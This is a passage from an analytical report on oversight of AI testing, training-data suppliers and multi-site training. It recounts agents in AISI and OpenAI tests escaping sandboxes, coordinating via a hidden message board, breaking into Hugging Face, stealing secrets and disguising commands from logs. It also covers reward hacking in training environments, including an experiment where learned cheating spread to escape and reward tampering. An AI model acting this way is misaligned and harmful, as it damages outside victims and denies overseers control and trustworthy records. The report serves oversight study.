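AISI therefore acted quickly once it had an alert, but the alert took up to three days to arrive. AISI was also somewhat lucky, because the agent had used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, the platform that hosted the project, and Tor traffic is conspicuous. An ordinary connection to GitHub would have looked normal in a test that allowed internet access. AISI acknowledges that its general monitoring caught the activity after the fact, and that it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

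OpenAI says it learned of the incident from AISI on 3 August, six days after AISI contained it. AISI published its report the next day, according to Cyber Daily. OpenAI's description of what GPT-5.6 Sol did relies on AISI's findings, much as its description of the Irregular incident relied on Irregular's. The delay in telling OpenAI did not prolong the incident, because AISI could stop the runs without asking either developer.

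As an outside tester, AISI had run both models involved when GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub access token that another developer's agent had left in public. A developer with only its own model's transcripts would have seen at most half of this exchange. Irregular had a similar view across its customers, but AISI published how many runs it had done, which models had misbehaved and which of its own decisions had contributed.

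### OpenAI's test and the missed alerts

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. The benchmark's maintainers did not help run the test, according to the Hugging Face timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards, and the test environment was not supposed to give the models direct internet access.

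These are the main dates in OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity, which responders trace to ExploitGym; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | A second alert leads responders to a serious compromise of an internal service, which they take offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations |
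| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who caused it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | The two companies connect their investigations |
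| 21 July | OpenAI publicly accepts that its models were responsible |

Engadget's *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*, relaying Reuters, puts the escape on 9 July and says the companies apparently didn't communicate until 20 July. But OpenAI's report puts the first outside connection on 8 July and includes the contact on 17 July. The later escape date would shorten the delay by about a day. The contact on 17 July, if anything, makes OpenAI look worse, because the company was asking the victim about the attack without suspecting its own agents.

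The alerts in June and July are more damaging than the delay, because OpenAI had enough information to act before the attack on Hugging Face. By 27 June, responders knew that agents in separate runs were communicating through an improvised message board. An internal team had observed similar messages and some forbidden internet access around the end of May. Yet OpenAI says that when it repaired the internal service on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or understand its significance. The agents were back on the internet within about a day of the tests resuming.

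This looks a lot like an accountability horizon inside a single company. No contract or trade secret kept the responders from telling their leaders about the message board, but the leaders still didn't learn about it in time. Moving a test in-house removes contractual barriers to sharing information, but someone still has to pass it on.

Responders were also slow to act on the 19 July alert. It arrived at 12:03 UTC, and they began stopping the runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 secrets, such as access keys, from a store that belonged to OpenAI. OpenAI considers this attack on its own systems separate from the one on Hugging Face, but it still shows how much an agent can do between an alert and a decision.

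### Evidence in several hands

OpenAI had the models' transcripts, its own security alerts and the messages the agents had exchanged. Hugging Face had the logs of the systems under attack. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it had analysed more than 17,000 recorded events and reported the intrusion to law enforcement, but it still didn't know which model was responsible.

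Companies with no connection to the test held some of the evidence. The agents had based their attack in a computing environment that belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from this environment, which let it match their commands to its own records. Modal's chief technology officer publicly confirmed on 28 July that a customer's assets had been hacked, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). Modal says its own platform was not compromised.

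The agents had also stored files in an account at another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. In updates to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had accessed four accounts, each on a different outside service, as part of the incident. They used one as a relay and another for storage, and only read from the other two. HiddenLayer, a security firm, separately found two public repositories where the agents had left material, and retrieved 510 files. Some had been taken during the breach, and their contents were largely intact.

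OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their findings almost by accident. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the files in the Organization 1 account and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack. It also reported that it had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same Organization 1 account in its own investigation. Until the companies compared these details, OpenAI had not linked the stolen credentials to the break-in, and Hugging Face had not identified who was responsible for it.

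The separation of evidence also affected conclusions about the agents' motives. Hugging Face, working mainly from the agents' commands, inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test solutions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, from METR and the research group Redwood Research, had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. It also found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

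OpenAI's transcripts were not a perfect record. In about 7% of those that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, an agent had at some point disguised which command it ran by making it look like a different one. All the examples they saw were small. OpenAI says none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders or monitors, which is hard to reconcile with this finding without knowing exactly which logs it means. A second set of logs from a company that wasn't running the test helps in a case like this, so the scattering of evidence that slowed attribution also made it easier to check what had happened.

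The independent investigation can't settle why OpenAI took so long to notice, so the detailed account of the missed alerts comes from OpenAI itself. OpenAI set the investigation's scope, which left out the company's own investigation process, the earlier incidents in training and the later attack on its infrastructure. The investigation formally covered events from 26 June, but virtually all the transcripts the investigators reviewed were from 7 July or later. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although the investigators say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

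### How the two operators compare

| | AISI | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| First known activity outside the intended boundary | 25 July | 8 July, after OpenAI resumed its tests |
| Alert that led the operator to stop the runs | 28 July | 19 July |
| Time to that alert | Up to about 3 days | About 11 days |
| Time from the alert to action | All runs ended within an hour | Responders began stopping runs after about 5.5 hours |
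| Who first resisted the activity | A maintainer of the open-source project | Hugging Face |
| Who held the transcripts | AISI | OpenAI |
| Who told the victims | AISI, partly through GitHub | Hugging Face found the intrusion itself; OpenAI later told it who was responsible |

In both cases an outsider was dealing with the agents before the operator stopped them. After the maintainer challenged the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, so AISI's run must have still been going. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and had begun containing it about a week before OpenAI understood that its models were involved. PyPI played the same role in one of the Irregular incidents. These outsiders responded well, but they had not agreed to be part of anyone's safety system, and a victim with less capable staff might not have noticed the agents' activity.

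Neither operator has faced much outside accountability. AISI said it would work with METR on an independent review, but they had not settled the scope when AISI published its report. OpenAI's repairs went through its internal safety group and a committee of its foundation's board. Schneier, a security technologist, asked why the US authorities weren't charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law. He compared the attack to the Morris worm, a 1988 experiment that spread across the early internet. One obstacle to charges is that the law generally requires intent, which would be difficult to prove against a company that didn't know what its agents were doing.

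### What two cases can and can't establish

These two incidents don't show that public bodies detect problems faster than companies, or that in-house tests are more dangerous than contracted ones. AISI was watching 122 runs, while OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. The OpenAI incident came mainly from an unreleased model that the company had trained to be unusually persistent, and AISI's agents happened to use a conspicuous network. Any of these differences could account for much of the gap in detection time.

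Both cases are also known only because somebody noticed them. Nobody has published how many similar tests OpenAI, AISI or private contractors completed without an incident, or how many incidents they missed. Without those numbers, it isn't possible to estimate how much risk a contractor adds.

The cases do show that having a single operator is not enough. OpenAI had nearly everything an overseer could ask for within one company and still took longer to notice than AISI did, so dividing the work can't explain that failure. It explains some of what happened afterwards, since no single party had enough evidence to identify the attacker, but this can happen whenever an attack crosses from one company's systems into another's, whoever ran the test.

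Better live monitoring would have helped in both arrangements. AISI thinks monitoring built for the test could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner, and is now introducing such monitoring. OpenAI says the system it has since deployed, which monitors the agents' reasoning and actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. The claim is plausible but not very strong evidence, because OpenAI expanded the system after learning what these agents had done, and a new incident may look different.

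Monitoring also has to lead to a decision. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company both missed warning signs and failed to act on them. The alert on 27 June is an example of the failure to act. The monitoring tool worked and responders correctly traced the activity, but the run continued. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The June alarm was real, so the rule would have required a pause if the alert had counted as that severe. A contractor's staff would need the same rule and the authority to end a run without waiting for the developer.

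## The Mercor breach and the chain of training-data suppliers

Data suppliers help shape a model much earlier than test contractors, who usually see it when it is nearly finished. The instructions suppliers receive can also reveal how the developer trains the model. In March 2026 a cyberattack hit one of the largest suppliers, Mercor, a San Francisco company whose customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The attackers got in through free software that none of those customers had supplied.

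### What developers buy

Mercor and competitors such as Scale AI and Surge AI recruit specialists, including doctors, lawyers and programmers, to produce material for training. Developers buy:

- Expert answers. A specialist writes a good response to a question, and the developer trains the model to imitate it.
- Ratings. A specialist grades the model's own responses, and the developer trains the model to produce more of what scored well. Al Bayan's *الراتب 1000 دولار في الساعة.. لماذا يخشى أصحاب هذه الوظائف من المستقبل؟*, which relays a New York Times report, gives the example of a law professor who reviews a model's memo as if a junior lawyer had written it.
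- Tasks and scoring rules for *reinforcement learning*, or training by reward. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule grades each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. A task, the simulated software around it and its scoring rule together make up an *RL environment*.

Reinforcement learning tries to make this average as high as possible:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,r(x, y)\,\big]$$

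Here $x$ is a task from the collection $D$, $y$ is what the model does when its internal settings are $\theta$, and $r$ is the score. If a developer buys both the tasks and the scoring rules, outsiders have written $D$ and $r$, which together define the goal of this stage of training.

Training material is worth stealing because it shows what a developer wants its model to do. For example, a scoring rule for legal memos might give three points for citing the right statute and deduct five for inventing a case. Anyone who reads it learns what the developer considers a good memo and which mistake it is trying to remove. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), drawing on reporting by Wired, lists data selection criteria, labelling protocols and training strategies among the secrets the breach may have exposed. A competitor with this material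 would still have to guess how the developer mixed the tasks and how long it trained on each, but it could skip a lot of trial and error.

### From the developer to the worker

About 30,000 people work for Mercor, according to New York Times figures cited in Al Bayan. They are Mercor's contractors, which makes them subcontractors to the developer.

Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes the experience of one of them, a communications expert whom the article calls Victoria because her contract has confidentiality clauses. An unnamed supplier hired her for a project at a leading AI developer, and she got little human guidance. Soon after she started, the developer sharply cut the time allowed for each task, workers went unpaid for tasks that ran over, and the project's workforce tripled. This is one person's account, but it suggests that a developer can closely control the pace of the work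 while knowing little about the workers.

The instructions also pass through other companies' software. TechInformed found in Mercor's help pages that projects can use Slack for messages, Airtable for tables and Notion for notes. Each may hold another copy of a developer's instructions, and the developer has to rely on Mercor to tell it where the copies are.

### From a security scanner to Mercor

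LiteLLM is open-source software that lets applications send requests to many companies' AI models through one interface. A hacking group called TeamPCP got into it through Trivy, an open-source security scanner. Most of the sequence of events comes from Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026) and the post *Security Townhall Updates* by LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief, Dholakia and Jaff (2026).

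1. On 19 March, TeamPCP used stolen credentials to publish a poisoned version of Trivy.
2. LiteLLM's build system installed the poisoned version automatically, because nobody had fixed which version of Trivy it should use. The passwords for publishing LiteLLM were stored where the scanner could read them, and TeamPCP took them.
3. On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, TeamPCP published a malicious version of LiteLLM on PyPI and soon added a second. PyPI blocked both after about 40 minutes.
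4. Computers that ran either version searched themselves for passwords and access keys and sent what they found to the attackers.
5. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, then claimed to have Mercor's data.

(The Next Web dates the malicious release to 27 March, but LiteLLM's own timeline is the better source.)

The connection between the last two steps is uncertain. Security researchers think TeamPCP had begun working with Lapsus$, but it was not clear how the gang obtained the data, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. The obvious explanation is that somebody used stolen keys to enter Mercor's systems.

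A company could install the malicious code without choosing LiteLLM, because other AI software installs LiteLLM as a component. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) warned of this route and reported that customers who used its official packaged version were safe, because that package specifies the exact version of each component. Mercor doesn't appear to have explained how the malicious version reached its systems.

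This was well past the developers' accountability horizon. OpenAI or Meta could have asked Mercor for a list of its software, and the list might have included LiteLLM, but it would not have shown that LiteLLM's build system ran an unpinned security scanner alongside its publishing passwords. PyPI cut the attack short from outside, as in one of the Irregular incidents.

After March, LiteLLM separated the parts of its build system and began signing releases digitally so that users could check where they came from. But on 21 October its own system built, signed and published another malicious version, according to LiteLLM's incident reports. Signatures help against an attacker who uploads a fake release from outside, as TeamPCP did in March, but not against one who controls the signing system. LiteLLM has published no link between the October release and Mercor, but the release shows that developers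 could not rely on the earlier repairs as proof of safety.

### What the attackers took

Mercor confirmed the incident on 31 March and was the first organisation to say publicly that the campaign had hit it, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), which tracks cyberattacks. Mercor has confirmed very little else.

| | What Mercor has confirmed | What others have claimed |
|---|---|---|
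| How it happened | The LiteLLM attack affected Mercor | Lapsus$ says it targeted Mercor and accessed its data |
| Amount taken | Nothing | Lapsus$ says about four terabytes |
| Customers' training material | Nothing | Unconfirmed reports say that datasets and details of secret projects may have leaked |
| Workers' personal data | Nothing specific; it was contacting "affected stakeholder groups" | Lawsuits allege that more than 40,000 people are at risk |

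The four-terabyte figure has gained credibility through repetition. The Next Web wrote that Mercor itself had found that this much data was exposed. Two days later, TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) reported that Mercor had not validated the figure, and Mercor doesn't appear to have done so since. Reports also differ on how much data the gang claimed to have. Smalley's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* put the claim at hundreds of gigabytes. The four-terabyte figure also appears in court filings, but only as an allegation, and the lawyers may have taken it from the same news reports.

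The size of the breach matters less than its contents. According to The Next Web's breakdown, the data included about three terabytes of recorded job interviews and identity documents, 939 gigabytes of source code and a 211-gigabyte user database. Their exposure is terrible for the workers but reveals little about how anyone trains a model. The samples that Lapsus$ published also included what looked like Slack messages and internal support tickets, which would take up far less space but could easily contain a customer's instructions.

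Later findings have revealed more about the wider attack than about Mercor's part in it. In August the security firm Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive from the LiteLLM attack and connected it to 2,488 corporate domains. Many of the files had no obvious owner, so some companies may have lost credentials without knowing it. Another firm, CloudSEK, reached a similar count but cautioned that it measured exposure, not confirmed breaches. The archive consists largely of credentials, so it can't show what anyone later did with them inside Mercor. Mercor hired outside forensic experts who could determine that, but it does not appear to have published their findings.

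### How the customers and workers responded

Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. A spokesperson confirmed this to the Wall Street Journal, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). Meta had still not resumed the work in late July, according to 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026), a Chinese report based mainly on The Information.

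OpenAI continued its projects while it investigated whether the breach had exposed its training data. Anthropic's response is unclear. The summary of The Next Web's article mentions an Anthropic investigation, but the body reports only that the company had not commented on its exposure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were all still listed as main customers in July.

Losing Meta did Mercor no visible financial harm. Its revenue for the first half of 2026 was $614 million, up 70% on a year earlier, and about 91% of it came from companies that build foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. In November investors valued Mercor at twice what they had a year before, according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026). Developers apparently needed the data more than they feared another leak, or they received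 private assurances that satisfied them. Either way, a customer's threat to leave seems to put little pressure on a supplier like Mercor.

In April, HR Dive counted at least four class actions in Northern California, all brought by people who had found work through Mercor. By 23 April the total was at least seven. The complaints allege that the breach exposed interview recordings, facial biometric data and screenshots of workers' computers. Hausfeld, one of the law firms suing, stresses on its page *Mercor Data Breach* that Mercor kept all this data in one place. Mercor strongly disputes the lawsuits' claims and calls them speculative. Schubert Jonckheer & Kolbe, a law firm that was looking for clients at the time, wrote in its *PRIVACY ALERT* (2026) on 9 April that Mercor had not reported the attack to state attorneys general. Mercor may have reported it later.

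One suit, filed in Texas, also names the company behind LiteLLM, as well as Delve, the firm that handled its security compliance, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki. These cases could force some of the companies to explain themselves in public, but they concern workers' personal data. A developer whose methods leaked would probably bring its complaint under a confidential contract, so outsiders might never learn what was lost or who paid for it.

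The plaintiffs allege that Mercor monitored workers' computers, including by taking screenshots, and shared the data with its customers. If so, some developers could see much more of their subcontractors' work than is usually assumed of a supply chain. The screenshots would help an auditor establish who wrote a task and how, but they would also give a thief pictures of confidential projects.

### An earlier leak that needed no hackers

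A year earlier, in June 2025, Business Insider reported that Scale AI had kept project documents for customers including Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Some of the documents were marked confidential. Scale AI responded by disabling public sharing of documents from its systems.

In principle, Scale AI's customers could have spotted this risk. The documents were instructions for work they had ordered, and although Scale AI controlled the sharing settings, a developer could have checked them in minutes by asking for the links its workers were using. Mercor's customers, by contrast, would have had to notice a bad software update during the 40 minutes it was available.

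Developers can reasonably be expected to inspect how a direct contractor stores their instructions, but not to audit every program that the contractor's software depends on. They therefore have to limit the damage that a break-in through one of those programs can do.

### Who checks a purchased task

A training task can do harm without leaking if it rewards the wrong thing. Suppose a model has to fix a faulty program and scores 1 if the program passes all ten tests and 0 otherwise. Honest repairs pass in 20% of attempts, for an average score of 0.2. Code that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers passes every time, so training favours it over honest repairs. Exploiting a scoring rule in this way is called *reward hacking*.

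The knowledge needed to catch such a flaw is divided. The person who wrote the task knows the intended solution, while the developer has the transcripts of its model attempting the task, where an unexpected shortcut would show up. A supplier can test its tasks on public models first, but it normally can't run them on the developer's unreleased models. If the developer finds a shortcut and drops the task without telling the supplier, the supplier may keep selling tasks with the same flaw.

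Pay can make this worse. A worker who loses money by going over the time limit, as Victoria's colleagues did, has a reason not to spend an extra half hour checking whether a scoring rule can be cheated. It is not publicly known how often this produces bad tasks.

Anthropic's August 2026 post on alignment and security gives the most detailed public account of checking environments. The company doesn't say whether it bought any of them. It describes itself as "producing" them and refers to their "owners", which suggests its own staff built many of them or were at least responsible for them. The account therefore shows how hard checking is for a developer with full access, but it can't be used to estimate how many purchased tasks are faulty.

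In February, while training Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had never mentioned one. The model had learned the habit in environments whose instructions did mention a reviewer. It had also learned to earn a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the environments. Only the developer could have done this, because it had both the transcripts and an earlier copy of the model to restore. A supplier whose task caused the habit would have had no way of knowing it had done so.

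By spring, Anthropic was creating environments faster than it could vet them. It had also found that misconfigurations had caused some runs to train on the model's written reasoning, which might teach a model to hide its real reasoning. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. Owners had to test and repair their environments, the company rebuilt its review process, and every repaired environment needed a new certification before returning to training.

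During the freeze, Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in use. That figure includes broken tasks and misconfigurations as well as reward hacking, so the share that taught a model to cheat was probably lower. The freeze didn't catch everything. Anthropic admits that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, which kept faulty environments in training longer. OpenAI's on-call staff made a similar mistake with the June alert before the Hugging Face attack.

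### Whether flawed tasks teach bad behaviour

Anthropic tested this by training a large model on 80 of its real environments that models had hacked during training or that reviewers had found hackable. It then put the model into simulations, some based on the UK AI Security Institute and Hugging Face incidents. The model broke out of its simulated test environment and attacked simulated outside systems. It would also tamper with its own reward, and would give advice on making bioweapons when that would satisfy a grader. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved nearly as badly in the cybersecurity simulations.

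The comparison with the earlier version of the same model is the strongest part of the experiment, because the extra training is the main thing that changed. It shows that cheating learned on ordinary tasks can spread to much more dangerous behaviour. But Anthropic selected the worst environments and used them in high concentration. A normal training run would mix them with many sound ones, and the experiment doesn't establish how many bad tasks it takes to do damage. Another language model simulated the results of every action, so nobody knows how closely the behaviour matches what the model would do on real systems.

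Anthropic suspects that the flaws it failed to remove contributed to its own incidents in 2026, but stresses that they were not the only cause. Its suspicion is plausible but unproven. The experiment matters for oversight mainly because it makes the quality of training tasks a safety issue. A developer that buys tasks should put them through at least the checks it applies to its own. It should also record which supplier and worker each task came from, so that if one turns out to be faulty, it can find the author's other tasks.

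### Whether splitting the work protects secrets

A developer might reply that it limits the damage from leaks by dividing its data work, so that no supplier sees the whole. This is partly right. Suppose it divides the work equally among four suppliers, and each has an independent 5% chance per year of a breach that exposes everything it holds. The chance that at least one of them leaks is

$$1 - 0.95^4 \approx 18.5\%,$$

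and the chance that all four do is

$$0.05^4 = 0.00000625, \text{ or 1 in 160,000}.$$

With a single supplier, the chance of losing everything in a given year would be 5%. The average share of the work lost per year is 5% whether one supplier holds all of it or four hold a quarter each. Splitting the work therefore replaces a rare total loss with more frequent small leaks, which is better if the whole is worth far more to a thief than four separate quarters.

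The numbers are invented, and they depend on the breaches being independent. The LiteLLM attack illustrates why they may not be, since all four suppliers may install the same package at about the same time. If there were a 1% chance per year that software used by all four exposed them together, a total loss would be about 1,600 times as likely as calculated.

For this division to protect a developer's secrets, each piece must also reveal little on its own. If one supplier handles law and another medicine, a breach at the first would expose the developer's complete method for training legal skills, though not its overall priorities. Giving the tasks to one supplier and the scoring rules to another would hide more. But then neither supplier could tell whether a rule rewards what the task was meant to teach, and the developer would have to catch every flaw itself.

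Splitting work among suppliers protects a developer's methods least when its competitors use the same suppliers. If four developers each give a quarter of their work to each of the same four companies, a breach at any one supplier exposes a quarter of every developer's methods. Each developer loses no more than it would with separate suppliers, but the thief can compare how four competitors train the same skill. A shared supplier is also a more attractive target, which makes an attack more likely.

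A supplier can carry knowledge between competitors without any breach. Its staff learn which tasks and scoring rules work, and they would find it hard to forget this on the next customer's project. The plaintiffs against Mercor allege more specifically that it trained customers' models on material that other companies may own. Mercor's general denial covers this allegation. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* cites two people who say that Mercor wants more customers in Asia, including Chinese model developers. American developers that see their methods as an advantage over China may find it harder to accept sharing a supplier with Chinese developers than with each other.

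A shared supplier has one advantage for quality. If it learns from one customer that a type of scoring rule is easy to cheat, it can fix the same fault in tasks for the others, much as Irregular could warn all its customers about an open network. Customers would have to let the supplier pass on a description of the fault, without the task itself. They would also have to report faults to the supplier, which a developer might not do if the fix also helps its competitors.

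A developer can reduce the risk more directly by having workers read instructions and submit answers in its own system. The supplier would still recruit and pay the workers but would store little of the project, so a stolen Mercor password would expose much less. The developer would also hold the record of who wrote each task, but it would have to secure the accounts of thousands of people it has never met.

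## One training run spread over several data centres

Developers buy training data and testing from other companies, but they usually direct the training themselves. Even so, a single training run can be spread across several sites with different owners, and each owner sees only the machines in its own buildings. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several neighbouring data-centre buildings, according to *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing. Other runs have used sites separated by oceans. Splitting a run across sites makes it harder for an overseer to establish its size, and therefore which rules apply to it.

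### Why the chips usually sit together

A model is a very long list of numbers, its *parameters*, and training adjusts them in small steps. At each step, the chips divide a batch of text between them. Each chip calculates a *gradient*, the direction in which to change every parameter so that the model better predicts that chip's share of the text. Before starting the next batch, the chips average their gradients and all make the same change, because otherwise their copies of the model would soon differ.

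The chips therefore exchange roughly a model's worth of data at every step, possibly several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Links between machines inside a data centre can carry up to 3.2 terabits per second. Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, had to work with 0.5 to 4 gigabits per second between sites, about a thousand times less. Home connections are far slower, and at 60 megabits per second, synchronising a 671-billion-parameter model at every step would stretch its training to 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

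Waiting is a problem too, because one slow or broken chip holds up all the others. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, simulated clusters in which each chip fails about once a year. With 1.2 million chips, something then breaks roughly every 26 seconds. A conventional system that can carry on with fewer chips did useful work 58% of the time, against 88% for the same chips divided into eight groups that didn't wait for each other. (Google's announcement, Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, gives 27% for the conventional method. That matches the paper's result for a system that can't carry on with fewer chips, so 58% is the fairer comparison.)

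The main reason to use several sites is electricity. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) puts the largest runs at well over 100 megawatts and cites projections of at least 5 gigawatts by 2030, which few places could supply. Epoch AI sketched a 10-gigawatt run across 23 American sites, each near a gas power plant with spare capacity, joined by 4,800 km of optical fibre. Synchronising the sites at every step would add at most five days to a 100-day run. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. A rich enough developer can therefore spread a run across half a continent without changing its training method, although Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses as long as they can power them.

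### Training apart and coming back together

*Low-communication training* is for sites without such expensive links. It lets separate groups of chips train one model while exchanging data only occasionally. The best-known method is DiLoCo, which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, developed at Google DeepMind. Each round has four steps:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
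2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the data for $H$ steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from those it started with. The result summarises everything it changed.
4. The sites average these summaries, use the average to update the shared model, and start the next round from the updated version.

In symbols, with $k$ sites, the shared model $\theta^{(t-1)}$ at the start of round $t$, and site $i$'s copy $\theta_i^{(t)}$ after its $H$ steps:

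$$\Delta^{(t)} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(\theta^{(t-1)} - \theta_i^{(t)}\big)$$

$$\theta^{(t)} = \mathrm{OuterOpt}\big(\theta^{(t-1)},\, \Delta^{(t)}\big)$$

The first line is the average change. In the second, $\mathrm{OuterOpt}$ is the rule for applying that change to the shared model.

Suppose one parameter starts the round at 1.00 and three sites finish with 0.90, 0.80 and 0.94. The differences are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.06, which average 0.12. The simplest rule subtracts 0.12 and gets 0.88, the average of the three copies. Douillard and colleagues got better results with Nesterov momentum, a rule that carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds. If the parameter had also fallen in those rounds, it would end up below 0.88.

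Surprisingly, this works even though the copies drift apart for hundreds of steps. In the 2023 experiments, eight groups of chips trained a 150-million-parameter model and synchronised every 500 steps. The model scored 15.02 on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, compared with 15.30 for conventional training with the same compute. But that model was tiny, and Epoch AI estimates from later experiments that going from one copy to eight reduces performance as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. Google's newer results are more favourable. Models trained with eight groups matched conventionally trained ones at up to 9 billion parameters, which is still small for a modern model, and Douillard, Rush and colleagues report that the comparison improves with scale.

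In the newer version, sites also no longer need to finish each round together. A central program, the *synchroniser*, collects updates from whichever sites are ready and sends back the combined result. A site that breaks down can rejoin later. In Google's simulation of eight data centres, the required bandwidth fell from 198 gigabits per second to 0.84.

### How much data INTELLECT-1 exchanged

INTELLECT-1 is a good example because its makers, led by the startup Prime Intellect, published the details. They trained a 10-billion-parameter model over 42 days in late 2024, on up to 14 servers at a time. Thirty providers in five countries contributed the machines. Each server trained for 100 steps, which took about 38 minutes, before exchanging its changes with the others.

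The servers compressed each change to one byte per parameter, so one summary took up 10 billion bytes, or 10 gigabytes. Conventional training would have sent a gradient at every step, normally at four bytes per parameter:

| | Conventional training | INTELLECT-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges in 38 minutes | 100 | 1 |
| Size of each exchange | 40 GB | 10 GB |
| Data in 38 minutes | 4,000 GB | 10 GB |
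| Average rate | 14 gigabits per second | 35 megabits per second |

The difference is a factor of 400, the same reduction that Jaghouar and colleagues report. The table counts each summary once, but the servers passed the data around a ring, which roughly doubles the traffic in both columns. Even the fastest link between the sites, at 4 gigabits per second, could not have kept up with conventional training.

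Distance slowed the run but did not come close to preventing it. An exchange typically took 103 seconds when all the servers were in the United States and 469 seconds when they were spread over three continents, so the share of time the servers spent computing fell from about 96% to 83%.

### One developer or many owners

Kryś and colleagues distinguish two arrangements that policy discussions often confuse. In *distributed* training, one organisation coordinates a run across several distant sites, whereas in *decentralised* training, a community contributes the machines and no central organisation coordinates them.

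INTELLECT-1, which Kryś and colleagues give as an example of decentralised training, fits the second definition only partly. Its machines had many owners, but Prime Intellect admitted only approved participants and its software kept a central list of the active servers. Kryś and colleagues acknowledge that no training system had yet become fully decentralised. For oversight, it is better to ask separately who owns the machines and who coordinates them, because a run with thirty owners and one coordinator still has someone overseers can contact.

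GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 are the clearest examples of a developer training a frontier model across several data centres, although neither OpenAI nor Google has said how far apart the sites were. Both models are now old, and developers seldom publish where they trained newer ones. Anthropic's disclosures about Opus 5, for example, don't say where it was trained. The best-documented distances come from tests. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart. Google used low-communication training for a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States. Microsoft is building a network of large data centres intended for training runs that span several sites.

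Runs with many owners are better documented, because their organisers want to attract contributors:

| Run | Parameters | Participants | Who could join |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 30 providers, up to 14 servers at once | Approved participants |
| INTELLECT-2 (2025) | 32 billion | Over 800 machines | Anyone |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | About 70 contributors | Anyone |
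| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 330 machines, mostly with consumer chips | Anyone |

*Covenant-72B* (2026) has the best claim to be the largest. Its developers call it substantially larger, in both parameters and compute, than earlier runs over globally distributed machines. The blockchain company 0G Labs (2026) disputes this, saying it trained a 107-billion-parameter model with China Mobile in July 2025. But in the same press release it announced that it was retraining the model publicly and would release the result, which suggests outsiders could not yet check the original. A run by a company and a network operator is also a weaker example of a community run than one that anybody could join.

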